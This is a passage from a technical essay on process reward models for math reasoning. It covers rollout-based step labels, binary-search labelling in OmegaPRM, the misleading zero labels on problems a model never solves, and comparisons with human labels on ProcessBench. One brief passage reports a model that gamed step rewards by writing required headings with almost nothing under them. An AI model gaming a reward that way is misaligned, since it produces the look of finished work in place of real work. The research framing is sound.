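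The upper bound on the chance that any rollout succeeds rises only in proportion to the number of solutions labelled. Math-Shepherd labels 30 solutions per problem, which takes 2,400 rollouts. With a one-in-a-million success rate, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 0.24%. Zihan Wang and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each MATH problem, averaging 11 steps, and completed each prefix eight times, for about 700 rollouts per problem. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance that any of those rollouts succeeds is about 50% at best.

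A model that has failed a task eight times may still have a 5% success rate on it, and the 80 rollouts on a ten-step solution would then contain four successes on average. The labels would show from which steps the model succeeded, which fresh attempts would not. So rollout labels can help with a task that the model has failed through bad luck. But as the success rate $p$ falls towards zero, successes become rarer in the rollouts at the same rate as in ordinary sampling.

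### The value of a good beginning

A rollout that starts from the ninth of ten correct steps has much less left to do than a full attempt, so one might expect it to succeed more often. It does, but the model first has to write nine correct steps. Let $P(h)$ be the probability that the model writes a particular prefix $h$, and $V(h)$ the value of that prefix. Every attempt passes through exactly one prefix of a given length, so the success rate is the average value of those prefixes:

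$$p = \sum_h P(h)\,V(h)$$

None of the terms is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. For any prefix that the model can write,

$$V(h) \le \frac{p}{P(h)}$$

If a model starts one attempt in a thousand with a certain first step and solves the problem once in a million attempts, that step has a value of at most 0.1%. The chance that eight rollouts from it all fail is then at least 99.2%. If the model's solve rate $p$ is exactly zero, every prefix with a non-zero probability also has a value of zero, wherever the solution is cut and however many rollouts are taken.

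The bound is weak for one exact piece of text, because any particular wording of several lines is very improbable. It is more useful for a group of prefixes, such as all those that begin with the same idea. In that case, $P$ is the probability of writing any of them, and the bound applies to their average value. Another version of the bound doesn't depend on wording. If an attempt reaches a prefix with a value of at least $v$, it goes on to succeed with probability at least $v$, so the probability of reaching such a prefix is at most $p/v$. With a success rate of one in a million, at most one attempt in 100,000 reaches a point from which the model would succeed at least 10% of the time.

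The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of a ten-step problem, where the model gets each step right one time in ten. About a hundred samples were enough when a person labelled each step as the model wrote it. With rollouts, the chance of finishing the problem after a correct first step is still only one in a billion, so it takes about a billion rollouts to tell that step from a wrong one. Only one candidate in ten is correct, so finding a good first step takes about ten billion rollouts, as many attempts as plain sampling needs to solve the whole problem. Human labels need far fewer samples because a person can recognise a correct step without finishing the solution, which a completer can't do.

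### Three correct steps and a mistake

Suppose a weak model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 6 nor 10, a question that is easy for current models. After subtracting the multiples of 6 and the multiples of 10, it should add back the numbers divisible by both, because it has subtracted them twice. Instead, it always subtracts them a third time and gets 701, when the right answer is $1000 - 166 - 100 + 33 = 767$.

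| Step | Human label | Successful rollouts | Hard label | Soft label | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 166 multiples of 6. | 1 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. There are 100 multiples of 10. | 1 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. There are 33 multiples of both. | 1 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. So the answer is 1000 − 166 − 100 − 33 = 701. | 0 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person who knows how to count overlapping groups labels the first three steps 1 and the fourth, which contains the mistake, 0. Training on these labels can make the first three steps more probable and the fourth less probable.

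All 24 rollouts from the first three prefixes repeat the mistake, and the eight from the fourth start with the wrong answer already written. The rollout labels would be the same if the model had written nonsense from the first line. The three correct steps have no value for this model because it can't use them to reach the correct answer.

### What the zeros do in training

When these labels are used as rewards, every step advantage is zero, so the update is zero and the compute used for the 32 rollouts is wasted. The same happens in GRPO when every attempt in a group fails.

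The method of Jiao and colleagues also learns nothing from such a problem, for a slightly different reason. They train on pairs of solutions, making one more probable than the other. Each pair contains either a right and a wrong solution, or two right ones that their PRM scores differently, so a never-solved problem yields no pairs.

The same zeros do harm when a PRM is trained on them, because cross-entropy treats a 0 as a negative label, not as missing information. A good PRM might score the four steps 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Its loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.42 against the human labels but 7.01 against the rollout labels, and nearly all of the latter comes from the three correct steps. A useless PRM that scores every step 0.1 has a loss of only 0.42 against the rollout labels. Training on the rollout labels would therefore push the good PRM towards the useless one by lowering its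 scores for correct steps.

A score of 0 is an accurate estimate of this model's chances. It becomes a problem when the PRM applies what it has learned to other problems, or when someone takes a low score to mean that a step is wrong. The sentence "There are 166 multiples of 6" could also occur in a solution to an easier problem, where its label would be 1. To fit both labels, the PRM has to learn how the two problems differ, and it may well end up scoring how hard a problem is for the completer. In discussing how to correct such labels, Xie and colleagues make the related point that when a completer fails after a correct step, the failure doesn't show whether the step was to blame.

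There is good evidence that correct steps get low labels mainly on hard problems. *SCAN* compared rollout labels from four completers with human labels on 3,400 solutions, and measured how often each completer solved each question in 16 attempts. When the labels placed the first mistake too early, the question was usually one the completer rarely solved. According to *SCAN*, a model too weak for an olympiad problem is unlikely to reach the answer from any prefix, which makes its labels noisy or uninformative.

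*SCAN* tries to correct for a weak completer by dividing each soft label by the completer's success rate on the question and capping the result at 1. If the completer solves a question 20% of the time and succeeds from a certain prefix 15% of the time, the corrected label is 0.75. The correction can only rescale existing successes, so if the completer never solves a question, the corrected label is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

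Two weaker results are also consistent with this. When Zihan Wang and colleagues used their PRM to choose among solutions, accuracy usually dropped if they included the scores of early steps. They attribute this to poor labels for those steps, where the completer still has to solve most of the problem. Jiao and colleagues found that adding process rewards to outcome-based training raised the accuracy of a small model, Gemma-2B, from 50.6% to 52.8% on GSM8K but lowered it from 16.0% to 15.7% on MATH. They suggest that the model was too weak on MATH to give reliable labels. A stronger model, DeepSeekMath-7B, improved from 46.3% to 46.8%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, even though each figure is an average of three runs.

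### Completers that know more

The bounds assume that the completer is no better than the model that wrote the solution. A stronger completer may succeed from prefixes that the original model could never finish, and its success rate on them can be far above $p$. In the divisibility example, any completer that counts overlaps correctly would succeed from the first three prefixes and perhaps fail from the fourth. Its labels would then match the human ones. The extra information comes from the completer's ability to count overlaps, which the original model lacks.

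Math-Shepherd had help of this sort. Peiyi Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-70B on different training sets and compared its labels with their own judgements of the 160 steps. The labels were markedly worse when the training set left out the questions those steps came from, so they concluded that a completer should see the questions in advance. This is sensible advice for producing good labels, but it means that part of the labels' quality came from the completer having already studied solutions to the same problems. A task that has never been solved usually has no such solutions.

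Peiyi Wang and colleagues gave the completer for the full dataset even more help by training it on MetaMathQA, a collection of 395,000 questions and worked answers that Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) describe in *MetaMath*. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much stronger model than the open models of the time, rephrased questions from the GSM8K and MATH training sets and wrote solutions to them. Yu and colleagues kept only solutions with the right answer. Some of their questions state the original answer and ask for one of the numbers in the problem instead. The completer was therefore trained on the problems it would later label, sometimes with the answer given in the question. Much of the information that replaced human step labels came from GPT-3.5-Turbo and the answer key.

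A completer can also be too strong. *SCAN* points out that a very capable completer may recover the right answer on an easy problem even from a wrong step. Every step then gets a label near 1, and the labels are as uninformative as if they were all 0. A completer therefore has to be strong enough to reach the right answer from good steps but not from bad ones, and later work on rollouts from a different model tries to find that balance.

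### Prefixes from somewhere else

The prefix bound also doesn't meaningfully limit a prefix's value when $P(h)$ is close to zero. A model may be able to finish a solution whose opening it would never write. If the weak model in the example is given "Add back the 33 numbers that were subtracted twice" as the fourth step, it only has to do the arithmetic. The value of that prefix could be close to 1 even though the model's success rate from the start is 0.

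Qu and colleagues' POPE, introduced earlier, uses this for problems that a model never answers correctly. According to *Cog-DRIFT* (2026), POPE supplies prefixes from a stronger model so that the model being trained can reach a reward. *Cog-DRIFT* rewrites the problem in simpler forms, so that the model can earn rewards on those first. Both approaches add outside information. Rollouts from one of POPE's prefixes can show how much the model can do alone after the hard part. They don't assign credit to anything in the model's own failed attempts, which start from prefixes the model wrote itself.

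### PRMs trained on other problems

A PRM can also score steps on a problem that has no rollouts. If it has learned from solved problems what a sound step looks like, it may score such steps highly even in a failed attempt at an unsolved problem. For example, it could give the three correct steps about divisibility a high score because similar steps led to right answers in the problems it was trained on. The bounds do not apply to these scores, since the successes behind them came from different tasks. Their accuracy depends on how well the PRM generalises.

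Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this by dividing MATH by difficulty. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a PRM on problems from the three easier levels, using Math-Shepherd labels for the PRM. They then ran reinforcement learning on all five levels, using only the PRM to score attempts at the two harder ones. Accuracy on hard test problems rose from 14.9% to 16.0%. Only about 270 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the gain was about three problems. Training only on easy problems with answer checks gave 15.3%, and another method that combined answer checks with the PRM on easy problems also reached 16.0%. Extending that method to the hard problems lowered its accuracy on hard test problems to 10.7%.

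With a PRM trained on human labels from PRM800K, the corresponding rise was from 12.2% to 14.9%. Answer checks on easy problems alone reached 14.1%. In both cases, most of the improvement on hard problems could be achieved without scoring any attempts at them. The model could also already solve some of these hard problems, getting about one in seven right on its first try.

*VeriGate* (2026) comes closer to this case. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for one pass through the data and kept the problems on which every sampled attempt had failed, 280 from GSM8K and 2,969 from MATH. Training on these problems with step-level scores then gave consistently better results than plain GRPO. This is encouraging because outcome rewards had provided no signal on these problems during the first pass. But failing every attempt in one pass is weak evidence of a very low success rate, and the model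 could probably have solved many of the problems with more attempts.

The same paper found that wrong solutions with high PRM scores were generally longer and had more steps than wrong solutions with low scores. Such high scores are especially risky on a problem with no successes, because the group has no right answer to outweigh them.

A PRM meant for problems that the model never solves may do better without such problems in its training data. Rollout labels on these problems would train it to give low scores to correct steps where partial credit is most needed. *SCAN* avoids this by running step-level rollouts only on questions that the model solves more often than a set threshold.

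## OmegaPRM and the questions removed because no rollout solved them

Running rollouts from every step takes so much compute that researchers at Google looked for a way to skip most of them. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues introduced OmegaPRM, an algorithm that produced 1.5 million step labels for MATH problems. Before building the dataset, they removed the questions their model never solved, and most later groups have done something similar.

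### Searching for the first mistake

OmegaPRM looks only for the first mistake in a failed solution, since Lightman and colleagues had trained a good PRM on labels that stop there. To find it by binary search, Luo and colleagues cut the solution in half and sample eight rollouts from the end of the first half. If any rollout reaches the right answer, they treat the first half as correct and search the second half. If none does, they conclude that the mistake is very likely in the first half and search there. They repeat this until one step remains.

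Suppose the first mistake in an eight-step solution is in step 7. Some rollouts from the end of step 4 succeed, so the mistake must be in steps 5 to 8. Some from the end of step 6 also succeed, which leaves steps 7 and 8. All rollouts from the end of step 7 fail, so the mistake is in step 7. Finding it this way takes 24 rollouts, whereas labelling every step would take 64.

Binary search makes a misleading zero more harmful. Suppose the first four steps are correct, but the model reaches the right answer from there only 10% of the time. All eight rollouts then fail with probability $0.9^8$, or about 43%. When they do, the search moves into the first half of the solution, which contains no mistake. Rollouts from step 5 or 6 might have succeeded and shown that step 4 was sound, but the search skips them.

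Luo and colleagues also keep the rollouts. Each one is a complete solution that shares its opening with the original, so they can search the failed ones for mistakes too. The solutions to a question form a tree that branches wherever a rollout began. A rollout becomes a candidate for further search only if the success rate of the prefix it started from is strictly between 0 and 1. If the rate is 1, there is no failed rollout to search, and if it is 0, they assume the mistake is already in the prefix.

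Among the candidates, Luo and colleagues favour rollouts that went wrong from a prefix with a high success rate, because the model should have been able to avoid those mistakes. The search ends after 100 rounds per question or when no candidates remain. With the same compute, it produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from labelling every step. They trained on a random tenth of the 15 million. They cut solutions into about 16 pieces, so binary search alone makes labelling only about four times more efficient. Most of the 75-fold gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts.

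### A search that always ends at step 1

When no rollout solves a question, the binary search places the mistake in step 1, whatever the solution contains. With eight steps, the rollouts from step 4 all fail, so the search moves to steps 1 to 4. The rollouts from step 2 also fail, which leaves steps 1 and 2. The rollouts from step 1 fail too, so the search picks step 1, even if the solution is sound until its last line.

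In the divisibility example, the search would test step 2 and then step 1, and report a mistake in the true statement "There are 166 multiples of 6". The real mistake is in step 4. When every step has a rollout label, a researcher can see that the labels are all zeros and suspect that the model can't solve the problem. The binary search returns a single location, which looks the same as a correctly located mistake. Because it uses fewer rollouts, it is also less likely to find even one that succeeds.

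The complete algorithm would not make this error on a question with no successes. It first samples attempts from the bare question, and if they all fail, the success rate is 0 and no attempt qualifies for a search. Questions that the model solves very rarely are more of a problem. At a success rate of 1%, eight attempts include at least one success about 7.7% of the time. A success makes the failed attempts eligible for a search, and most of those searches will end at step 1.

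### Thirty-two rollouts per question

Luo and colleagues report in an appendix that they ran 32 rollouts on each of the 12,000 training questions. They dropped every question that no rollout answered correctly as too hard, and every question that all rollouts answered correctly as too easy. They explain that rollouts could otherwise mislabel correct steps on the hard questions and wrong steps on the easy ones.

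A question with success rate $p$ has at least one correct answer among 32 with probability $1-(1-p)^{32}$. The table compares this with the probability that all eight rollouts used for each label fail from a prefix with the same success rate.

| Success rate | Question passes the "too hard" test | Eight rollouts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 99.2% |
| 1% | 27.5% | 92.3% |
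| 5% | 80.6% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 96.6% | 43.0% |

So the filter keeps nearly all questions that the model solves one time in ten, about a quarter of those it solves one time in a hundred, and none that it never solves. The training set has no labels from the questions where partial credit would be most useful. Dropping those questions avoids false labels, but OmegaPRM's results, including a small advantage over PRM800K, are therefore no evidence that rollout labels work on them.

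The filter doesn't remove every misleading zero. If a question with a 1% success rate passes the filter, a correct first step that leaves the rate at 1% will get a zero 92% of the time. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude such noise completely. They also tried training on pairs of alternative steps, at least one of which had a positive success rate. Two steps with zeros form no pair, so this method doesn't count them as evidence of a mistake. But the resulting PRM classified only 64.2% of steps correctly, compared with 70.1% for one trained on soft labels.

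Whether a question is too hard depends on the model. Luo and colleagues used a version of Gemini Pro that solved about 51% of MATH test problems. A current model would solve many of the questions they removed, so the same filter would remove a different set, the ones that the new model never solves.

In the abstract, Luo and colleagues describe the process as running without human intervention or supervision, but in the limitations section they write that "human supervision is still necessary". People have to supply each question and its correct answer. They contrast this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, and say their method would need adapting for open-ended tasks.

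### Zero scores in later methods

One way to keep a never-solved question is to give it to a stronger model. *ReARTeR* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a PRM for answering questions with retrieved documents, and reports that rollout labels on difficult questions were often zero. It uses OmegaPRM on questions that its model solves sometimes but not always. If the model never solves a question, *ReARTeR* switches to a stronger model, and discards the question if that model fails too. The new information comes from the stronger model, and the data still lacks the questions that neither model can solve.

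*From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) runs more rollouts when the value estimate is more uncertain, from six per prefix up to 32. Prefixes with values between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 rollouts on average, and those below 0.2 received only 6.9. This is an efficient way to estimate values, but finding rare successes would take more rollouts on the low-value prefixes, not fewer. Seven failures in a row are still compatible with a value of about 0.35.

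Some correct steps in Ma and colleagues' data have low estimated values. For example, they estimated a value of 0.18 for a step that proposes using the Euclidean algorithm, a standard method that works, to find the greatest common factor of 1001 and 2431.

Labels based on relative progress need a special rule for success rates of zero. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write tests for faulty programs. A successful test has an input that triggers the bug and the output that a correct program would give. The researchers first dropped tasks on which all eight sampled responses failed or all succeeded. For the rest, they divided the success rate after each step by the rate before it, and labeled the step positive if the ratio was at least 0.9.

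If the rate before the step is 0, the ratio is undefined. Gan and colleagues then label the step positive only if the rate after it is at least 0.5, so with eight rollouts, at least four must succeed. If only one succeeds, the step gets a negative label, even though that success is the first sign that the model can do the task. In a solution where no rollout ever succeeds, every step gets a negative label.

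To check the rollout labels, Gan and colleagues had a second language model judge each step, and kept a solution only if the judge agreed with all of its labels. This reduced about 55,200 solutions to 23,100. The check can catch a correct step with a misleading label of zero, but it then discards the whole solution instead of correcting the label.

They are equally cautious in reinforcement learning, where they add the PRM's scores only to fully successful attempts. When they added the scores to every attempt, the model learned to write the required headings with almost nothing under them. Its success rate was 23.3%, compared with 25.2% for ordinary GRPO and 27.7% when only successful attempts received the scores. In the best version, failed attempts get no credit from the PRM, but they can still earn some from running the programs, which shows whether the input triggered the bug and whether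 the predicted output was right.

Selecting training data for efficiency also works against hard questions. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) ranks solutions by how mixed and how reliable their rollout labels are. A PRM trained on a tenth of the data, chosen this way, did at least as well as one trained on all of it. A solution whose labels are all zero has no mixture, which counts against it in this ranking. The paper also finds that steps labelled positive after very few successful rollouts mostly add noise, and the first success on a nearly impossible question would produce such a label.

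### Step rewards learned from outcomes

Some methods train a PRM without any rollouts from intermediate steps. *FreePRM* (2025) labels every step correct if the final answer is right and incorrect if it is wrong. The steps of a never-solved question therefore all get zeros, as in Math-Shepherd, but with much less compute. The PRM can also assign probability to a third "buffer" state when a label seems unreliable. This may reduce the effect of false labels, but any information about which labels are false has to come from other questions.

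Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, derive step rewards from an outcome reward model. Their reward for a complete solution $y$ compares its probability under the model they are training, $\pi_\theta$, with its probability under a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum, and each step's share of the sum is its reward. Yuan and colleagues proved that the running total after $t$ steps, $q_t$, is a kind of average of the outcome reward over all the ways the reference model might continue:

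$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \,\middle|\, \text{first } t \text{ steps}\right]$$

This average lies between the mean outcome reward of the continuations, which corresponds to a soft label, and the maximum, which corresponds to a hard label. The method therefore gets a value for every prefix using only complete solutions. In the paper's experiments, collecting data and training took about a thirty-ninth of the compute used by its own version of Math-Shepherd.

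The equation holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It guarantees that the step rewards are consistent with the model's own outcome rewards, but those can still be wrong. The running total is 0 before the first step, so if the model gives every attempt at a question the same reward, that reward must be 0, and so must the reward for every step. A perfectly trained outcome model would give equal rewards on a never-solved question, because all the attempts are equally bad, and would therefore give no partial credit.

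What Yuan and colleagues' method can learn from failures depends on how they train it. One version learns from pairs of a right and a wrong solution to the same question, so it cannot use a question that was never solved. Another uses cross-entropy and accepts unpaired solutions. This version still helped to choose better answers when trained on just one solution per question, so it can use a question with only a failed solution. But it can learn what distinguishes good solutions from bad ones only if the model has solved some other question. If every solution in the dataset had failed, training would only lower the reward for each of them, and nothing would show which steps were sound.

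Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, update such a reward model throughout reinforcement learning, so that it adapts as the model it scores changes. On challenging mathematics problems, this needed 2.5 times fewer samples than outcome rewards alone. However, they first check the final answers and drop any question that the scored model solves less than 20% of the time. With four attempts per question, at least one has to succeed for either model to be trained on that question.

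## Human and rollout labels compared on the same base model

The most direct comparison of human and rollout labels comes from Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models. They trained four PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, using a different set of labelled solutions each time:

- 860,000 solutions with rollout labels. Qwen2-Math models wrote the solutions, and Qwen2.5-Math models completed each prefix eight times. The labels were hard, and the researchers dropped every step after the first 0.
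- The same 860,000 solutions with labels from an AI judge, the larger model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which read each solution and checked it step by step.
- 440,000 solutions from Math-Shepherd, with that dataset's own rollout labels.
- 264,000 solutions from PRM800K, with human labels.

### Finding the first wrong step

The main test was *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from the same team. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open language models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder datasets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. People with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution as free of mistakes, and a PRM has to match those labels.

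One problem is to find a whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 with $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. The first two steps of the solution correctly use the 360° period of cosine to reduce 568° to 208°. The third step uses $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$, which has the wrong sign. A PRM passes this case only if it marks the first two steps correct and the third incorrect.

The annotators had reference solutions, because even doctoral students in mathematics hesitated without them. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of up to five annotators agreed on it, and discarded about 30%. They acknowledge that this may have removed some particularly hard problems.

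The benchmark combines two accuracies into an F1 score. Let $a$ be the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM finds the first wrong step, and $b$ the share of flawless solutions that it accepts. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two numbers and stays close to the lower one. A PRM that accepts every solution scores 0 because it never finds a mistake. The table gives the F1 scores of the four PRMs as percentages.

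| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Qwen solutions | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| AI judge, same solutions | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| People, PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Qwen's rollout labels did best on grade-school problems, but the human labels did better on everything harder, by 15 points on MATH and 31 on OlympiadBench, even though they covered less than a third as many solutions. PRM800K contains only MATH problems, so the PRM trained on it had to generalise to the olympiad problems. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low F1 on this benchmark for a PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels.

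Partial credit matters most in solutions that end in a wrong answer, and 500 of the OlympiadBench solutions do. Zhang and colleagues report separate results for flawed solutions that reach the right answer, so the results for the failed solutions can be calculated by subtraction. The PRM trained on PRM800K found the first mistake in about 37% of the failed solutions, and the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd in about 8%. To find the first mistake, a PRM must credit every step before it, so these figures come close to measuring partial credit. They don't quite measure it on never-solved tasks, because the models that failed these problems might have solved them on another try.

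### Choosing among eight attempts

The order reversed by a small margin when Zhang and colleagues used the PRMs to choose the best of eight solutions. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the chosen solution was right 65.9% of the time with Qwen's rollout labels and 64.9% with PRM800K's human labels. The judge's labels gave 65.3% and Math-Shepherd 64.3%. Majority voting beat all four, at 66.2%. Minerva Math alone accounted for more than two thirds of the one-point advantage of Qwen's rollout labels over human labels. On OlympiadBench, where the F1 scores differ by 31 points, the PRM trained on human labels was 0.4 points better at choosing solutions.

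This kind of test, called best-of-N selection, cannot measure partial credit on tasks the model never solves, because it needs a correct attempt to select. In this experiment, none of the eight solutions was correct for 40.4% of OlympiadBench problems. On those problems, a PRM that recognised every sound step would score the same as one that picked at random.

Selection is also a poor measure of step judgement on problems the model does solve. Zheng and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A PRM that correctly marks down such a solution may choose one with a wrong answer instead, and lose a point that a more lenient PRM would keep.

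How step scores are combined also matters. Zhang and colleagues multiplied them, which makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct. A PRM trained on rollout labels estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so its score for the last step already reflects the whole solution. Using only that last score worked better than multiplying for these PRMs, but worse for those trained on human or judge labels. In several published PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Their scores seem to depend largely on the final answer, much as an outcome reward model's would.

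### Why earlier comparisons favoured rollout labels

Peiyi Wang and colleagues reported that Math-Shepherd beat PRM800K on MATH when used to choose among up to 256 solutions. They attributed this to their dataset being four times as large and to its solutions coming from open models like those that wrote the solutions being ranked, whereas a GPT-4 model had written the solutions in PRM800K. Neither reason concerns the accuracy of the labels. In their limitations section, they left a thorough comparison of human and automatic labels to future work.

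Luo and colleagues also found an advantage for rollout labels. They took a majority vote among 64 Gemini Pro solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Weighting the votes by PRM scores solved 69.4% of the problems with OmegaPRM and 67.6% with PRM800K, while the unweighted vote solved 67.2%. OmegaPRM's advantage over PRM800K is nine problems. Gemini Pro had also produced the rollouts for OmegaPRM, so OmegaPRM was trained on solutions similar to those it scored.

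Both results come from selecting among solutions, where Zhang and colleagues also found little difference. When they trained their own base model on each of the two public datasets, the PRM800K version scored 0.6 points higher than the Math-Shepherd version with eight solutions and 0.3 points higher with 64. With eight solutions from a 72-billion-parameter model, the Math-Shepherd version scored 0.1 points higher. The earlier reports are therefore compatible with the ProcessBench results. Rollout labels are about as good as human labels for picking out a right answer, but much worse for finding a wrong step on a hard problem.

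The ProcessBench comparison is somewhat uneven. PRM800K had the smallest dataset and the least familiar solutions, which should both have put it at a disadvantage. But its labellers had nearly the same task as the ProcessBench annotators, marking the first step that a person considers wrong. A benchmark that measured how likely a given model was to finish the solution might well favour rollout labels.

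### Misleading zeros as an explanation

The zero-success problem may explain the widening gap, since misleading zeros on hard problems could teach the PRM to reject correct work. The PRM trained on Qwen's rollout labels accepted 91.2% of the flawless solutions on GSM8K, 71.9% on MATH and only 41.3% on OlympiadBench. With PRM800K, the figure fell only from 95.3% on GSM8K to 87.3% on OlympiadBench.

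The PRM trained on the judge's labels used the same base model and the same 860,000 solutions, yet it accepted 97.1% of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions. The rollout labels must therefore have caused most of the rejections.

A correct step can end up rejected without the problem being unsolvable. With eight rollouts, a prefix of value $v$ gets a hard label of 1 with probability $1-(1-v)^8$. A PRM that learned these probabilities perfectly would score the step below 0.5, the usual cut-off, whenever

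$$v < 1 - 0.5^{1/8} \approx 8.3\%$$

So a process reward model that fit the labels perfectly would reject correct steps on problems the completer rarely or never solves.

Several facts suggest that misleading zeros are not the main explanation. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd also learned from rollout labels, but it had the opposite fault. It accepted 93.8% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions but found the first mistake in only 7.4% of the flawed ones. Its training problems came from GSM8K and MATH, and its completer had already been trained on them, so its training data probably contained fewer misleading zeros and more wrong steps labeled 1.

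Rejected correct solutions also account for little of the F1 gap. Qwen's rollout-trained PRM found the first mistake in 12.7% of the flawed OlympiadBench solutions, while the model trained on PRM800K found it in 35.7%. If the rollout-trained PRM had accepted correct solutions as often as the PRM800K model but found no more mistakes, its F1 would have risen only from 19.4 to 22.2.

Some of those failures could come from misleading zeros, since a PRM that rejects a correct early step never reaches the real mistake. A rough calculation suggests that these are a minority. Flawless OlympiadBench solutions average 8.7 steps, so an acceptance rate of 41.3% corresponds to rejecting about one correct step in ten. If the first mistake is in the fourth step, the PRM would wrongly reject an earlier step in about a quarter of cases. The 12.7% result then implies that it recognised only about one wrong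 step in six. This assumes that false alarms are spread evenly, though they may well cluster on the hardest problems.

The flawless solutions in ProcessBench all reach the right answer, so some model had solved each of these problems. General-purpose models wrote 248 of the 339 flawless OlympiadBench solutions, and most of those models are weaker at mathematics than the Qwen2.5-Math completers. The completers could probably have finished most of these solutions, so the PRM's low scores were wrong even as estimates of the completers' chances of success. The PRM may have learned from zero labels on other problems to give low scores to anything that looks like an olympiad problem. That would be an indirect effect of zero success, but the published results can't confirm it.

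PRM800K could be used to isolate the cause, since its steps already have human labels. A researcher would label the same steps with rollouts, then run the completer from scratch a few hundred times on each problem to find the problems it never solves. One PRM would train on the human labels, a second on the rollout labels, and a third on the rollout labels with human labels substituted on the never-solved problems. If the third PRM did nearly as well as the first, the cause would be the zeros on never-solved problems. If it did no better than the second, the cause would be the labels on problems the completer can solve. Labelling the 800,000 steps with eight rollouts each would take 6.4 million rollouts, fewer than Zhang and colleagues ran for their own dataset.

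### How often rollout labels are wrong

*SCAN* measured how often rollout labels put the first mistake in the wrong place in ProcessBench solutions. The rate was 56.2% with Llama-3.1-8B as the completer and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These figures include both marks that came too early and marks that came too late. The early marks, which underrate correct steps, were on questions the completer rarely solved. With the stronger Qwen model, the late marks were mostly on easy questions, where it could recover from a mistake, while with the Llama model they were spread more evenly.

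A stronger completer therefore reduces one kind of error and can increase the other. More rollouts have the same mixed effect on hard labels, and Xie and colleagues found a large gap between rollout and human labels however many rollouts they ran. If a completer succeeds 5% of the time from a correct step on a hard problem, and also 5% of the time from a wrong step on an easier one, going from eight rollouts to 32 makes a label of 1 more likely for both steps, though only the first should get it. More rollouts can't separate the two steps, because the completer is equally likely to succeed from either.

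With these labels, Zhang and colleagues found it best to count a step as wrong only if all eight rollouts failed. Performance fell as they raised the number of successes a step needed to count as correct. So a single success out of eight seems to be better evidence of a correct step than of a lucky recovery from a wrong one, at least on average. A step with no successes counts as wrong at any cut-off.

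Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, analysed the sampling error in soft labels. They proved that the fraction of successful rollouts is an unbiased estimate of a prefix's value $V$, with variance

$$\frac{V(1-V)}{N}$$

and that no other unbiased estimate from the same rollouts has a smaller variance. With eight rollouts, the standard error is about 18 percentage points at a value of 50%. At a value of 5% it is about 8 points, which is more than the value itself. Their method averages the estimate for a step with the estimate for the next one, which reduces the variance about as much as running 25% more rollouts.

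When a step's value is exactly 0, the variance is also 0, and averaging the step's label with the next step's label of 0 still gives 0. Statistical methods can reduce the error in estimating a step's value, but they can't make that value a measure of whether the step is correct.

### What filtering and denoising recover

Zhang and colleagues combined their two kinds of automatic label through "consensus filtering", which kept a solution only if the rollout label and the AI judge's label put the first mistake in the same place. Only about 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on those did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. They then filtered a larger dataset of 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million and trained their released PRM on it.

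*SCAN* denoised its labels without an outside judge. It left out questions that the completer rarely solves and softened the labels just before the apparent first mistake, since the real one is often nearby. This reduced the share of misplaced first mistakes from 56.2% to 19.1% for the Llama completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% for the Qwen completer. Some of this improvement presumably comes from dropping the hard questions.

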